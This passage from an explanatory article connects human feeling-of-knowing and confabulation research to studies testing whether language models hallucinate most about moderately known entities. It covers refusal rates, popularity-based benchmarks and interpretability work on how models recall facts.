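The researchers take the rapid improvement as a sign that the brain damage had not destroyed the patients' ability to check their memories. They propose that people check when competing memories make them uncertain, and that in these patients no competing memories arose, so a single memory felt right. After the treatment, patients were less sure of the few confabulations they still produced. Their scores on tests of executive function did not change significantly, which is further evidence against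 the executive account. But the treatment trained attention during learning as well as caution during recall, and the rise in correct answers suggests that patients had learned more of the material, so the trial cannot separate better learning from better checking.

The trial also has weaknesses. The researchers assigned patients by order of referral and later by where they lived, not at random, and the therapist knew who was in which group. They decided on the final sample after analysing the first 12 patients, and registered the trial only once they had the results. Patients on the waiting list had no alternative activity, so some of the benefit could come from a therapist's attention, though attention alone seems unlikely to have cut confabulations by nearly three quarters. Evidence that the effect lasts comes from only five patients. Three averaged 14.7 confabulations after three months,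 one had none after nine months and one had six after 18 months. The researchers excluded anyone with a history of alcohol abuse, so nobody yet knows whether the treatment would help a patient like C.

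## How do people judge that they know something they have not yet recalled?

A patient's false answer shows that some check on memory has failed, but not how the check normally works. Psychologists have mostly studied the normal check in healthy people, by asking them about things they cannot recall at that moment. People who cannot name the author of a novel may still feel sure they would recognize the name in a list, and they are often right. This raises the question of how they can judge this without recalling the answer.

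### Hart's test

*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) introduced the standard procedure in two small experiments, with 22 and 16 people. People first try to recall the answer to a question. If they fail, they judge whether they would recognise it. Then they take a multiple-choice test. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) give the example of a question about the solar system with the choices Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter.

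Suppose Anna fails to recall eight answers and expects to recognise only four of them. On a four-choice test, she gets three of those four right and one of the other four, which is what guessing would give. Researchers usually score such results with a gamma correlation. They pair each question Anna felt she knew with each one she felt she didn't, which makes 16 pairs, and drop the six in which she got both right or both wrong. In nine of the remaining pairs, she was right only on the question she felt she knew, and in one she was right only on the other question. Gamma is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1), or 0.8. Perfect predictions give 1, and predictions unrelated to the results give 0. Like AUROC, gamma depends only on order, so a person who is far too confident about everything can still score well.

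Hart found the feeling of knowing a fairly accurate guide to what people would recognise, and many later studies have found it better than chance but far from perfect. He thought the mind has a monitor that detects whether an item is in memory even when retrieval fails. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this to a computer's directory, which lists the files on a disk without opening them. Such a monitor would save people from searching for things that aren't there. People do search longer when the feeling is strong, although Nelson and colleagues found this only when people eventually gave no answer, not when they answered wrongly.

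Many researchers have since given up the idea of a monitor with direct access to memory. They think people unconsciously infer what they know from clues. The two main candidates for these clues are the familiarity of the question and the amount of information that comes to mind.

### Familiar questions

Lynne Reder proposed that a question produces a quick feeling of knowing before people search their memory for the answer, and that the strength of this feeling depends on how familiar the question seems. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, tested this with arithmetic. People saw a problem and had to decide very quickly whether they already knew the answer or needed to work it out. Some problems came up many times during the experiment, so people learned their answers.

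The crucial problems were new but built from familiar parts. People who had repeatedly seen 25 + 39 were more likely to say they knew the answer to 25 + 46 or 25 × 39, and the likelihood increased with how often they had seen the parts. They had never learned the answers to these new problems, so they could not have been detecting stored ones.

The same thing happens with words. In Schwartz and Metcalfe's *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, people learned pairs of words and later tried to recall the second word from the first. If they had earlier rated the first word for pleasantness, they had a stronger feeling of knowing the second but were no better at recalling it. Generating the second word during learning, instead of reading it, improved recall but did not change the feeling of knowing.

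### Fragments that come to mind

Koriat argues that people judge whether they know something by what comes to mind when they search their memory for it. Someone trying to recall a name may come up with its first letter, its rhythm or a similar name. The feeling of knowing gets stronger as more of these fragments come to mind, and as they come more easily. People cannot tell directly whether a fragment is correct, so wrong ones should strengthen the feeling too.

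Koriat thought that earlier studies had missed this because of how experimenters applied Hart's procedure. A person asked to name the tiny principality between France and Spain would get the next question if they said Andorra. If they said Liechtenstein, they would be asked to judge how likely they were to recognise the correct answer, and being asked revealed that they were wrong. Koriat therefore asked for a judgement every time.

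He showed 30 students 40 strings of four consonants, one at a time, for a second each. After 18 seconds of naming the colours of printed words, the students reported as many letters as they could remember. To discourage guessing, he gave them a point for each correct letter but nothing if any letter was wrong. They then estimated their chance of recognising the whole string, and tried to pick it out of eight strings.

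| Letters reported | Average estimate | Correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 12% |
| 1 | 21% | 53% |
| 2 | 40% | 51% |
| 3 | 64% | 70% |
| 4 | 88% | 90% |

These totals include wrong letters. When Koriat compared cases with the same number of correct letters, extra wrong ones raised the students' estimates in 19 of 20 comparisons, but mostly lowered their actual chance of recognising the string. Twice, a student reported all four letters of the *previous* string. The estimates averaged 90% in these two cases, although every letter was wrong. Schnider's patients made a similar mistake on a much larger scale when they mistook pictures from an earlier run for pictures they had just seen.

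The estimates were nonetheless good overall, because 89% of the letters that students reported were correct. Koriat argues that the feeling of knowing is accurate only because most of what comes to mind is right. As his account predicts, the feeling is inaccurate for questions that bring mostly wrong answers to mind, which researchers call deceptive questions.

### Why Yale feels easier than William and Mary

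Researchers asked a group of Israelis a deceptive question, which US state Yale University is in. Nobody gave the right answer, but 42% gave a wrong one, naming nine different states between them. Those who gave no answer thought they had a 45% chance of recognising the right one, but only 8% did. The researchers asked a second group which state the College of William and Mary is in. Nobody in that group offered an answer, and they had little feeling of knowing it.

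*The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) uses this example to combine the two explanations. Both questions have the same possible answers, the 50 states, but only Yale is a famous name. In the paper's model, a familiar name prompts people to search their memory, and the candidates they find strengthen the feeling of knowing. If the name is unfamiliar, they hardly search, so the number of candidates they could have found makes little difference. The Israelis knew Yale's name but not its location, the combination that is dangerous for language models under the mid-frequency hypothesis.

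To test the model, Koriat and Levy-Sadot wrote questions in sets of four. One set asked who composed *Swan Lake*, who choreographed it, and the same about a little-known ballet, *The Legend of Joseph*. People can list more composers than choreographers, so the questions varied both the familiarity of the name and the number of candidates. Forty students tried to answer and then estimated their chance of picking the right answer from four options, where guessing would give 25%. Their estimates averaged 49% for familiar names and 33% for unfamiliar ones. They were also higher when there were more candidates, mainly for familiar names, although having more candidates should logically make people less confident of choosing the right one.

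The students actually scored 28% on the multiple-choice test, close to guessing. In eight of the 18 sets, nobody had recalled any correct answers, but the estimates followed the same pattern. A monitor that detects stored answers could hardly have produced that pattern.

In a second experiment, 60 students decided in advance which two-choice questions would count towards a bonus, gaining a point for each right answer and losing one for each wrong answer. Those who had ten seconds to think accepted 70% of the questions about familiar names and 28% of those about unfamiliar names. They later chose the right answer to only about 48% of the familiar questions, slightly worse than chance. The questions were unusually hard, and the wrong choice was always the most common mistake from the first experiment, so people would do better in ordinary life. But the students' willingness to bet followed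 the familiarity of the name much more closely than it followed their knowledge.

The evidence is weaker on the order in which these clues act. The number of candidates affected even quick decisions, which students made in an average of 1.7 seconds. That should not happen if people judge first by familiarity and only later by what they find. Koriat and Levy-Sadot suggest that some associations come to mind automatically as people read a question, before any deliberate search. They also acknowledge an earlier study of the tip-of-the-tongue feeling, using imaginary animals, in which the amount of information mattered only when familiarity was *low*. They could not explain the difference. We can therefore be fairly confident that both clues affect the feeling of knowing, but less confident that one determines whether the other has an effect.

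### Knowing that you don't know

People often recognise their ignorance very quickly. When asked for the middle name of a mayor they have never heard of, they say "I don't know" without trying to remember. Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey studied such decisions in 1981. Koriat and Levy-Sadot, summarising this and later work, report that making an unanswerable question more familiar slows people's "don't know" answers and makes them more likely to say, wrongly, that they know.

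People can take longer to admit they don't know something after learning that it is unknown. In Klin, Guzman and Levine's *Knowing That You Don't Know* (1997), people read stories and answered questions about them. In some conditions, they said "don't know" faster about things the story never mentioned than about things it described as unknown. The less familiar a question was, the faster they could dismiss it. Saying that something is unknown makes the topic more familiar, so readers have to retrieve the statement before they can answer.

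People can also work out that they don't know. A woman asked whether she has ever met a president may have no memory of it and conclude that she hasn't, because she would surely remember. If she has no memory of an ordinary Wednesday ten years ago, she would conclude only that she has forgotten it, since people rarely remember such days.

This distinction may help explain why Kopelman's patients C and AB invented more answers about forgotten days than about the world. People can dismiss Princess Lolita with a quick check of familiarity, but nothing in a question about 13 March 1985 is unfamiliar, so they have to work out that they cannot remember that day. Perhaps these patients could still make the quick check but could no longer do this reasoning, though no one has tested this explanation.

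Healthy people sometimes fail to notice their ignorance too. In 2003, Delroy Paulhus and colleagues described a way to measure this, called overclaiming. They asked people how familiar they were with a list of names and terms, some of which the researchers had made up. Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning reported in 2015 that people who thought they knew a lot about personal finance were more likely to claim to know invented financial terms, such as "pre-rated stocks".

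Such terms consist of familiar words, so people may be making the same mistake as with the new arithmetic problems. But Atir and her colleagues also found that people who had just done well on an easy geography quiz claimed to know more places that don't exist. Since the quiz could not have made the invented names more familiar, it probably made people feel more expert, and they then judged what they knew partly by what an expert should know.

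### Poor memory and poor judgement of memory

Some amnesic patients judge their memory well, which one might not expect if people judge it by what comes to mind. In 1986, Arthur Shimamura and Larry Squire gave feeling-of-knowing tests to patients with Korsakoff syndrome and to people whose amnesia had other causes, including electroconvulsive therapy. The Korsakoff patients were poor at predicting which answers they would recognise. The other amnesic patients predicted about as well as healthy people, although their memory was also bad.

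Jeri Janowsky, Shimamura and Squire found the reverse combination in 1989. Their patients with frontal lobe damage were not amnesic, but they were poor at predicting what they would recognise from recently learned sentences. The two studies suggest that people can lose either their memory or their ability to judge it without losing the other. In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) more cautiously cite the two studies only as evidence that such patients' monitoring may be impaired.

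Several things limit what these studies can explain about confabulation. Korsakoff syndrome affects more than one part of the brain, and McCormick and colleagues warn that older studies often located frontal damage imprecisely. The researchers also did not select patients for confabulation. Feeling-of-knowing tests concern answers that people have failed to retrieve, while a confabulating patient has retrieved an answer and trusts it. That trust is closer to the feeling of rightness, which has to be tested by measuring people's confidence in the answers they give.

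### Deciding whether to answer

Koriat and Goldsmith's own work measures this kind of confidence. In their model, a person asked a question retrieves the best answer available, estimates the probability that it is correct (*monitoring*), and compares that probability with a criterion (*control*). The person gives the answer if the probability reaches the criterion and otherwise says "I don't know". The criterion depends on the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one.

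Suppose Ben has an answer in mind for each of ten questions. In order, his confidence in them is 100%, 95%, 90%, 80%, 75%, 60%, 50%, 40%, 20% and 10%. The first four answers, the sixth and the eighth are correct. The results depend on his criterion:

| Criterion | Answers given | Correct answers | Accuracy (share of given answers that are correct) | Quantity (share of all questions answered correctly) |
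|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (must answer) | 10 | 6 | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 7 | 5 | 71% | 50% |
| 80% | 4 | 4 | 100% | 40% |

When Ben is stricter, he makes fewer mistakes but also withholds two correct answers. He would avoid this loss only if his confidence perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones. If his confidence had nothing to do with whether he was right, a stricter criterion would make him withhold correct answers without making the answers he gave more accurate.

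Koriat and Goldsmith tested the model on 71 students with 60 general-knowledge questions. The students first answered every question, guessing if necessary, and rated their confidence. They then retook the test and could skip questions. Some earned one shekel for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer, so it paid to answer whenever they were at least 50% sure. Others lost ten shekels for each wrong answer, so it paid to answer only if their probability *p* of being right was at least 10(1 − *p*), which requires *p* to be at least about 91%.

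The students' choices implied that, on average, they needed to be 61% confident to answer when the penalty was small and 84% confident when it was large. They adjusted to the stakes, but less than they should have. A simple cut-off on confidence correctly predicted 92% of their decisions to answer or skip. Students who had to recall answers rather than choose from options got 47% right when they had to answer every question. When they could skip questions, 76% of the answers they gave were correct with the small penalty and 88% with the large one. After adjusting for an initial difference between the groups, Koriat and Goldsmith found that the larger penalty also reduced the number of correct answers.

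They then gave 30 other students a mixture of ordinary and deceptive questions. One deceptive question asked for the capital of Australia, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. The students' average confidence was 31% for ordinary questions and 32% for deceptive ones, but they got 28% of the ordinary questions right and only 12% of the deceptive ones. The gamma correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.90 for the ordinary questions and 0.26 for the deceptive ones.

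The students used about the same criterion for answering ordinary and deceptive questions. When they could skip questions, 75% of their answers to ordinary questions were right, but only 21% of their answers to deceptive ones were. Difficulty alone does not explain the gap. Koriat and Goldsmith assembled a set of ordinary and very difficult questions. When students had to answer every question, they did just as badly on this set as on the deceptive questions. When they could skip, their accuracy on this set rose to 63%. The students could decline to answer and had a reasonable criterion for doing so, but neither helped with deceptive questions, where wrong answers felt right.

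The model leaves out one reason people give answers they doubt. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precise to be, so that someone unsure of a date could name a century instead of a year. People who knew little often gave answers that were more precise than their confidence justified, because a vaguer answer would have given the listener almost no information. Ackerman and Goldsmith therefore added a second criterion, that an answer be informative enough. When people know too little to meet both the confidence and informativeness criteria, they have to violate one or say "don't know".

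The therapists in the Granada trial told patients to say nothing rather than guess, which in the model's terms means using a stricter criterion. But a stricter criterion cannot produce new correct answers, so the treatment must also have changed what the patients retrieved.

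## Do models hallucinate most about moderately known entities?

The students in Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment made fewer mistakes when they could skip questions. How many false answers a model gives also depends on how often it declines to answer. The mid-frequency hypothesis predicts that false answers peak for moderately known entities, so testing it requires counting refusals as well as mistakes.

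### When a middle peak can occur

As in the example of the film star and the potter, a model's hallucination rate is the chance that it answers multiplied by the chance that its answer is wrong. If *r* is its refusal rate for entities of similar popularity, and *a* is the share of its answers that are correct, this is

*H* = (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*).

A model's overall accuracy, the share of all questions it answers correctly, is (1 − *r*)*a*. Every question ends in a refusal, a correct answer or a false answer, so *H* is also 1 minus the refusal rate minus the overall accuracy. From one popularity band to the next, hallucinations become more common only if the refusal rate falls by more than overall accuracy rises.

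These invented numbers produce a peak:

| Entities | Refusal rate *r* | Correct among answers *a* | Overall accuracy | Hallucination rate *H* | *H* if the model never refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.95 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Famous | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.931 | 0.049 | 0.05 |

From rare to middle entities, the refusal rate falls by 0.60 but overall accuracy rises by only 0.275, so *H* rises by 0.325. From middle to famous entities, the refusal rate falls from 0.28 to zero while accuracy rises by 0.651, so *H* falls by 0.371.

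The last column again declines steadily. It assumes that the model would do as well on the questions it now refuses as on those it answers. The model would probably do worse on them, which would raise the figures, especially for rare entities.

Hallucination can peak in the middle group only if the model refuses many questions about rare entities. With the other numbers unchanged, it has to refuse more than 56% of them. If it refused only half, *H* for rare entities would be 0.475, higher than for the middle group. The models in Brzezinka's first study almost never refused, so they could not have produced this peak.

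The pattern also depends on the measure. For someone who already has an answer from the model, the relevant measure is 1 − *a*, the chance that the answer is false, which falls from 95% to 60% to 5% in the example. Even where *H* peaks in the middle, a study that reports only the error rate among answered questions would show a steady decline, and one that reports only overall accuracy would show a steady rise.

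### Accuracy rises with popularity

Early research on the long tail mostly measured accuracy. Zhong and colleagues summarise two of the best-known results. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that models answer factual questions better when their training text contains more relevant documents. Alex Mallen and colleagues found in 2023 that models struggle with facts about entities whose Wikipedia pages get few views. According to Li and Shi, who cite both studies, accuracy on rare facts grows roughly with the logarithm of popularity, so each tenfold increase in popularity adds a similar amount of accuracy.

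Zhong and colleagues tested newer models on 9,108 academic papers from eight disciplines. They sorted the papers into 13 bands by citation count and gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each paper's title and year. The models had to return only a list of authors. Averaged over the three models, 98% of the names were false for papers with at most two citations, 86% for papers with 129 to 256, and 24% for papers with more than 4,096. The share of false names fell from each band to the next most cited, except in one case where it rose by half a percentage point.

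After the team adjusted for the number of authors, title length, year and field, each doubling of a paper's citations still cut the odds of error by about a third.

The models tended to add more false names in disciplines where papers usually have more authors. For papers with a single author, they listed 2.5 names on average, and 2.3 of them were false. They listed 3.1 names for single-author papers in medicine, where large teams are normal, and 2.1 in mathematics. Many answers also mixed correct and false names. When GPT-4o got at least one author right, 34% of the names it put first were wrong, compared with 76% of those it put tenth.

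These results neither support nor contradict a middle peak, because the instructions gave no option to decline. With *r* fixed at zero, *H* equals 1 − *a*, so it must fall as accuracy rises. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant free to decline might invent authors less often, and leave measuring the difference to future work.

Brzezinka did not force his models to answer. His second dataset has 1,440 Polish names: 300 real athletes, 300 cities, 300 writers and 300 musicians, plus 60 invented names for each group. He divided each group of real entities into tenths by their Polish Wikipedia views over 12 months. He searched for each invented name to check that it did not exist, and matched the invented names to the real ones by token count so that length would not reveal which were invented. He asked the models who or what each entity is and requested a one-sentence answer.

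To measure correctness, he sampled five answers about each of 240 real entities from the largest model in each of four families, and had Claude Opus 4.8 grade them. Bielik-11B, a Polish model, was right 6% of the time about the least viewed tenth of entities and 68% of the time about the most viewed tenth, and its accuracy rose at every step between. PLLuM-12B, which its developers adapted to Polish, did poorly except in the top tenth, where it reached 43%. Qwen3-14B, which has no such adaptation, reached only 16% in that tenth. None of these three models refuses to answer, so they hallucinate less about more popular entities, as the formula implies.

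The fourth model, Gemma-4-12B, does refuse, but the scoring hid the pattern in its results. Its correctness looked flat across the ten groups because the judge marked about 88% of its explicit refusals as correct. A reply such as "I don't know this person" contains no false claim about the person. Brzezinka then had GPT-5.2 mark a sample of the same answers under identical instructions. GPT-5.2 accepted 20% of Gemma's answers, compared with 37% for the first judge. On the questions Gemma answered, its accuracy rose from zero in the least viewed tenth to 25% in the most viewed.

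So even for the most popular Polish entities, three quarters of Gemma's answers were false. If Gemma answered more than a third more often about these entities than about the most obscure ones, its hallucination rate would be highest in the top tenth. The correctness figures alone don't show whether it did. A test needs a wide range of entities because an athlete whom every Pole knows may be only a moderately known entity for Gemma, and a list of Polish entities may then cover only the rising side of the curve.

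### Recognising authors without recalling them

One result on academic papers does peak for moderately known papers, although it is not a hallucination rate. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4o a multiple-choice test on the same 9,108 papers. Each question offered the true author list and three equally long lists of other authors from the same field. Like Hart's experiments on people, this tests whether information the model fails to produce is still in its memory.

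The team compared the results with a theory of human recall that John Anderson and Gordon Bower published in 1972. In their theory, a person recalls something by first retrieving a candidate and then recognising it as correct. A multiple-choice test removes the first step. This should help people little if their memory is too weak even for recognition, or so strong that they can recall the answer anyway. The gap between recognition and recall should therefore be widest for memories of intermediate strength.

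The recall scores below give partial credit for incomplete lists. The recognition scores are adjusted so that guessing earns 0% and perfect performance earns 100%.

| Citations | Recall | Recognition | Gap | Recognition, harder test | Gap, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.9% | 78.9% | 78.0 | 52.8% | 51.9 |
| 9–16 | 3.4% | 89.3% | 85.9 | 61.3% | 57.9 |
| 129–256 | 7.5% | 98.3% | 90.9 | 78.7% | 71.2 |
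| 1,025–2,048 | 27.1% | 98.2% | 71.1 | 86.8% | 59.6 |
| More than 4,096 | 64.5% | 100.0% | 35.5 | 94.5% | 30.0 |

In the main test, the gap between recognition and recall peaks for papers with 65 to 256 citations, which supports only part of the prediction. The gap narrows sharply for famous papers, but once recognition is almost perfect, any gain in recall has to shrink it. For the least cited papers, where the theory predicts a small gap, it is already 78 points.

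GPT-4o may have chosen some of these author lists without remembering the paper, because a few names that suit the topic could be enough to rule out three random teams. In the harder test, the researchers kept the first author and replaced one other author with one of the first author's actual collaborators. Recognition of the least cited papers fell to 52.8%, and the middle peak became more pronounced.

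Even this test may be too easy. Suppose the true authors are Adler, Banerjee and Costa, and the wrong options are Adler, Xu and Costa; Adler, Banerjee and Yilmaz; and Adler, Zhang and Costa. Someone who has never heard of the paper can pick the right list because Banerjee and Costa each appear more often than any alternative, and only one list has both. This shortcut works whenever the wrong lists replace different authors. It might also explain why another version of the test, which swapped in one random name from the same field, was barely harder than the original.

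The peak therefore suggests where a model is most likely to have something in memory that it cannot produce on demand. If recognition makes models willing to answer, that is also where they should hallucinate most. But GPT-4o could not decline in either test, so the data contain no evidence about its willingness. (The team's study of other models' hidden states is a separate matter.)

### Counting refusals and mistakes together

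Li and Shi asked 36 models to describe each of 4,685 entities in about 150 words, and told them to reply "unknown" if they did not recognise the name. Each question included a short description, such as a person's job and field. A judge, Gemini 3 Flash, gave credit for recognition if the reply contained at least one specific, correct fact that the model could not have guessed from the description. An entity's NameRank is the share of models that earned this credit.

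As expected, refusals were common for groups of entities that few models recognised, such as the contributors to a large technical report, and close to zero for groups that almost every model recognised. Some models refused often, but others never did and wrote a confident biography for any name. Over the whole study, about a third of the replies that were not refusals contained no fact that earned credit.

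The most useful data for testing the hypothesis come from 258 news events of 2021 to 2023. Li and Shi divided them into tenths by the number of times people viewed the event's Wikipedia article in its first year. The last column here is what remains after subtracting recognised answers and refusals from 100%:

| Tenth | Typical views in first year | Recognised | Refused | Answered without recognition |
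|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2,415 | 61% | 12% | 27% |
| 3rd | 16,514 | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| 5th | 67,583 | 77% | 6% | 17% |
| 7th | 251,374 | 83% | 4% | 13% |
| 10th | 3,312,033 | 95% | 1% | 4% |

The share of answers without recognition falls from 27% for the least viewed events to 4% for the most viewed, with no peak in the middle, and the groups omitted from the table fit this pattern. This is evidence against a peak for these events, but only weak evidence against the hypothesis in general, because the models rarely refused. For the least viewed events to fall below the fifth group's 17%, the models would have had to refuse about 45% of the questions about them instead of 12%, assuming that their other answers stayed equally good. All of these events have Wikipedia articles, and most of the models knew something about even the least viewed ones, so the sample includes no truly obscure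 events.

Averaging over 36 models could also hide a peak. One model may have learned little about an event that another has learned well, so their peaks would fall in different places. Models that never refuse would add a steady decline to the average.

The scoring is a more serious problem. An answer with one correct fact and several invented ones counts as recognition. Suppose a model correctly says that Tobias Renn, the imaginary potter, exhibited in a certain town, then makes up his birthplace and his teacher. The answer would get full credit, although it contains the kind of hallucination the hypothesis predicts. Conversely, an answer that doesn't count as recognition may be vague rather than false. The last column therefore measures something close to failure to recognise the event, which should decline steadily on any theory.

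*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that separates these cases better. The model must write a short overview of an entity that includes three specific facts, such as Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. The software sets aside refusals, then checks whether the overview fits the entity at all. It checks each of the three facts only if the overview fits. A model that identifies someone correctly but invents the details would pass the first check and fail the second.

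The benchmark, which was run on 25 models, also estimates each entity's popularity from seven statistics, including page views and the length of its Wikipedia page. It uses popularity to adjust accuracy for the difficulty of the questions, and gives a refusal one point out of three. Those choices make scores fairer to compare, but a single score can't show whether hallucination peaks for moderately known entities. Researchers would have to plot refusals and both kinds of error separately against popularity to find out.

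The middle peak is still more a prediction than a finding. The formula shows that it must appear if refusals fall quickly enough before accuracy catches up. The studies by Zhong, Brzezinka, and Li and Shi document the rise in accuracy well, but none shows the full pattern in one model, with few hallucinations about obscure entities, more about moderately known ones, and few again about famous ones.

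### When frequency explains little

Some studies find that frequency or fame hardly predicts errors. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked three models to assign codes to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. The codes come from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of numbered medical concepts. The team counted a code as a hallucination if it did not exist in the current US edition. When the models received the exact phrases to code, 14 to 19% of their codes were hallucinations.

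Models invented codes for rare concepts only slightly more often than for common ones. The correlation between a concept's frequency and the rate of invented codes was −0.04, so frequency explained less than 0.2% of the variation. The frequency of the phrase itself had no significant effect.

This result is weaker evidence against frequency effects than it looks. Born and colleagues estimated frequency from 100,000 discharge summaries, not from the models' training text. Doctors write "hypertension" constantly but have little reason to write its SNOMED number beside it. A model could therefore know a great deal about hypertension and still have seen its code only a few times. The measure also leaves out real codes for the wrong illness, which are false answers too. (The researchers' company sells a competing coding system, but that matters more for their comparisons of accuracy than for this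 correlation.)

In their data, all three models also invented a smaller share of codes when they chose which phrases to code than when they had to code every phrase on a list. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share was 10.9% instead of 13.6%. Being able to skip difficult phrases may explain the difference, but the researchers did not design the comparison to test this.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) report a more surprising result about fame in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They paired scientists with similar careers and wrote 2,925 descriptions, each of which fitted both people in a pair except for one fact that ruled one of them out. For example, a description of a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity could fit Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. Given only the description and the two names, the models chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37% of the time.

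Every model did better when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, which is the opposite of what a simple preference for famous names would produce. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little time to reason, chose wrongly 17% of the time in those cases and 34% of the time otherwise. Errors also fell when at least one scientist was in the top 1% for fame.

This is evidence against a simple bias towards famous names, but it is consistent with models knowing more about famous people. To rule out Einstein, a model needs to know what Einstein did. Hu and colleagues also found that knowing the facts was not always enough, since in 61% of the same Claude model's mistakes, it had answered separate questions about both scientists correctly. Mistakes of this kind would keep *a* below 1 even for entities that a model knows well. The test cannot show whether hallucination peaks for moderately known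 entities, though, because the models had to choose one of two names.

Popularity may also be a poor measure of what a model has learned. Li and Shi found that page views correlated strongly with recognition among athletes (0.86) and actors (0.83), but hardly at all among computer science professors (0.11). A website that tracked US visa appointments for up to a million people had a NameRank of 0.39, while nanoGPT, a programming project with a far smaller audience, scored 0.78. People shared what the visa site did more than its name, so its users left little text for models to learn from. If page views rank entities differently from how well a model knows them, a real peak in hallucination would be spread out and harder to see.

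### Some questions invite answers more than others

Whether a model answers or declines also depends on what the question asks. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* reports an experiment on four models with seven or eight billion parameters. The researchers asked each model 200 questions of each of 15 kinds about made-up entities, such as which country an invented landmark is in or who runs an invented company. Since the entities did not exist, any specific answer was a hallucination.

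They then used real examples to measure how linear each relation is. For a relation such as landmark to country, they looked for a single matrix and offset that would bring a model's hidden state for any landmark close to its hidden state for the right country. The better this worked on landmarks they had held back, the more linear the relation was. The country of a landmark scored 0.94 and the head of a company scored 0.62.

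The more linear a relation was, the more often models answered instead of refusing, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84 across the four models. The researchers suggest that when one general rule connects names to answers, a model can easily produce a plausible answer for a name it has never seen. For instance, a model placed the fictional Tedoso Hall in the United States. When a relation is less regular, the model has no such rule and may be more likely to decline.

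The evidence is a correlation over only 15 relations. A simpler explanation is that a country is easier to guess than a company head because there are far fewer possible answers. The researchers still found an effect of linearity after adjusting for how varied the answers to each question are, but they accept that they could not fully separate linearity from answer variety.

The result complicates any search for a middle peak, because models do not always decline questions about obscure entities. For questions that models readily answer about invented entities, hallucinations may be most common for the rarest entities, with no peak in the middle. A peak is more likely for questions that models usually decline when they do not recognise the name. A study that asked different questions about obscure and famous entities could therefore create a peak or hide one. A fair test would ask one model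 the same question, such as where a person was born, about people at every level of popularity.

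## How does a model decide to answer or decline when it reads a name?

Hallucinations can peak for moderately known entities only if a model often declines questions about unknown ones. Researchers have examined models' hidden states as they read famous, obscure and invented names to find out what makes them decline. In some models, recognising a name seems to switch off a tendency to decline, as the mid-frequency hypothesis requires. Other models answer nearly every question, even though their hidden states differ between real and invented names.

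### How a model recalls a fact

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct answer is Apple. For each model, they used about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly.

Besides attention heads, each layer in these models has a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The heads and the MLP both add their results to the token's hidden state, so a token that enters the layer with state *h* leaves with *h* + *a* + *m*, where *a* comes from the attention heads and *m* from the MLP. Geva and colleagues could therefore set *a* or *m* to zero in chosen layers, or stop one token from receiving information from another, and measure what the model lost.

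Recall starts at the name's last token, where MLPs in the early layers add information about the entity to the hidden state. Researchers examined this state by converting it into a ranking of the whole vocabulary, the same way a model converts its final hidden state into a prediction. For Iron Man, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Tony" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity. Switching off the early MLPs in GPT-2 cut this share by about 88%, while switching off the attention heads cut it by less than 30%.

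Meanwhile, the words "is owned by" influence the hidden state at the end of the sentence, which comes to reflect what kind of fact should follow. Attention heads in the upper layers then carry the matching fact from the name to the end. Blocking this route reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. The heads pick out the relevant fact even when other information about the entity is more prominent. In the hidden state at the name, the right answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, but it ranked first in what the heads passed on.

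None of these steps checks whether the hidden state contains the fact. If the hidden state for Tobias Renn, the imaginary potter, contains "Denmark" but no birthplace, a Danish town would still fit the question. This would explain why invented facts are often plausible, but it is an inference, since Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers. Their vocabulary rankings also show only approximately what a hidden state contains, especially in early layers.

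### Signals for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues looked for a signal that could serve as such a check in Gemma 2. A single number in a hidden state usually reflects many things at once, so they used sparse autoencoders to separate them. For a hidden state **x**, a sparse autoencoder computes a much longer list of numbers,

**a** = JumpReLU(**x**W₁ + **b**₁),

where JumpReLU sets every number below a learned threshold to zero. It then rebuilds the hidden state from this list as **x̂** = **a**W₂ + **b**₂. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

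‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in **a**).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards having few active entries in **a**. Each entry of **a** is the activation of one latent, and the matching row of W₂ is that latent's direction in the space of hidden states. Because only a few latents are active at a time, researchers can often work out what a latent responds to by reading the passages that activate it.

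The team labeled entities as known or unknown by having Gemma complete statements about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They dropped the in-between cases, which removed many moderately known entities but not necessarily all of them. A name the model had seen often would still count as unknown if the model failed every question about it.

The team then gave each latent a separation score, the share of known entities that activate it minus the share of unknown entities that do. A latent that is active for 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. For a latent that marks unknown names, the score is the unknown share minus the known share. The team looked for latents that scored well on all four kinds of entity, and excluded any active on more than 2% of random words. Otherwise a latent that responds only to film titles, or to almost any text, could have ranked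 highest.

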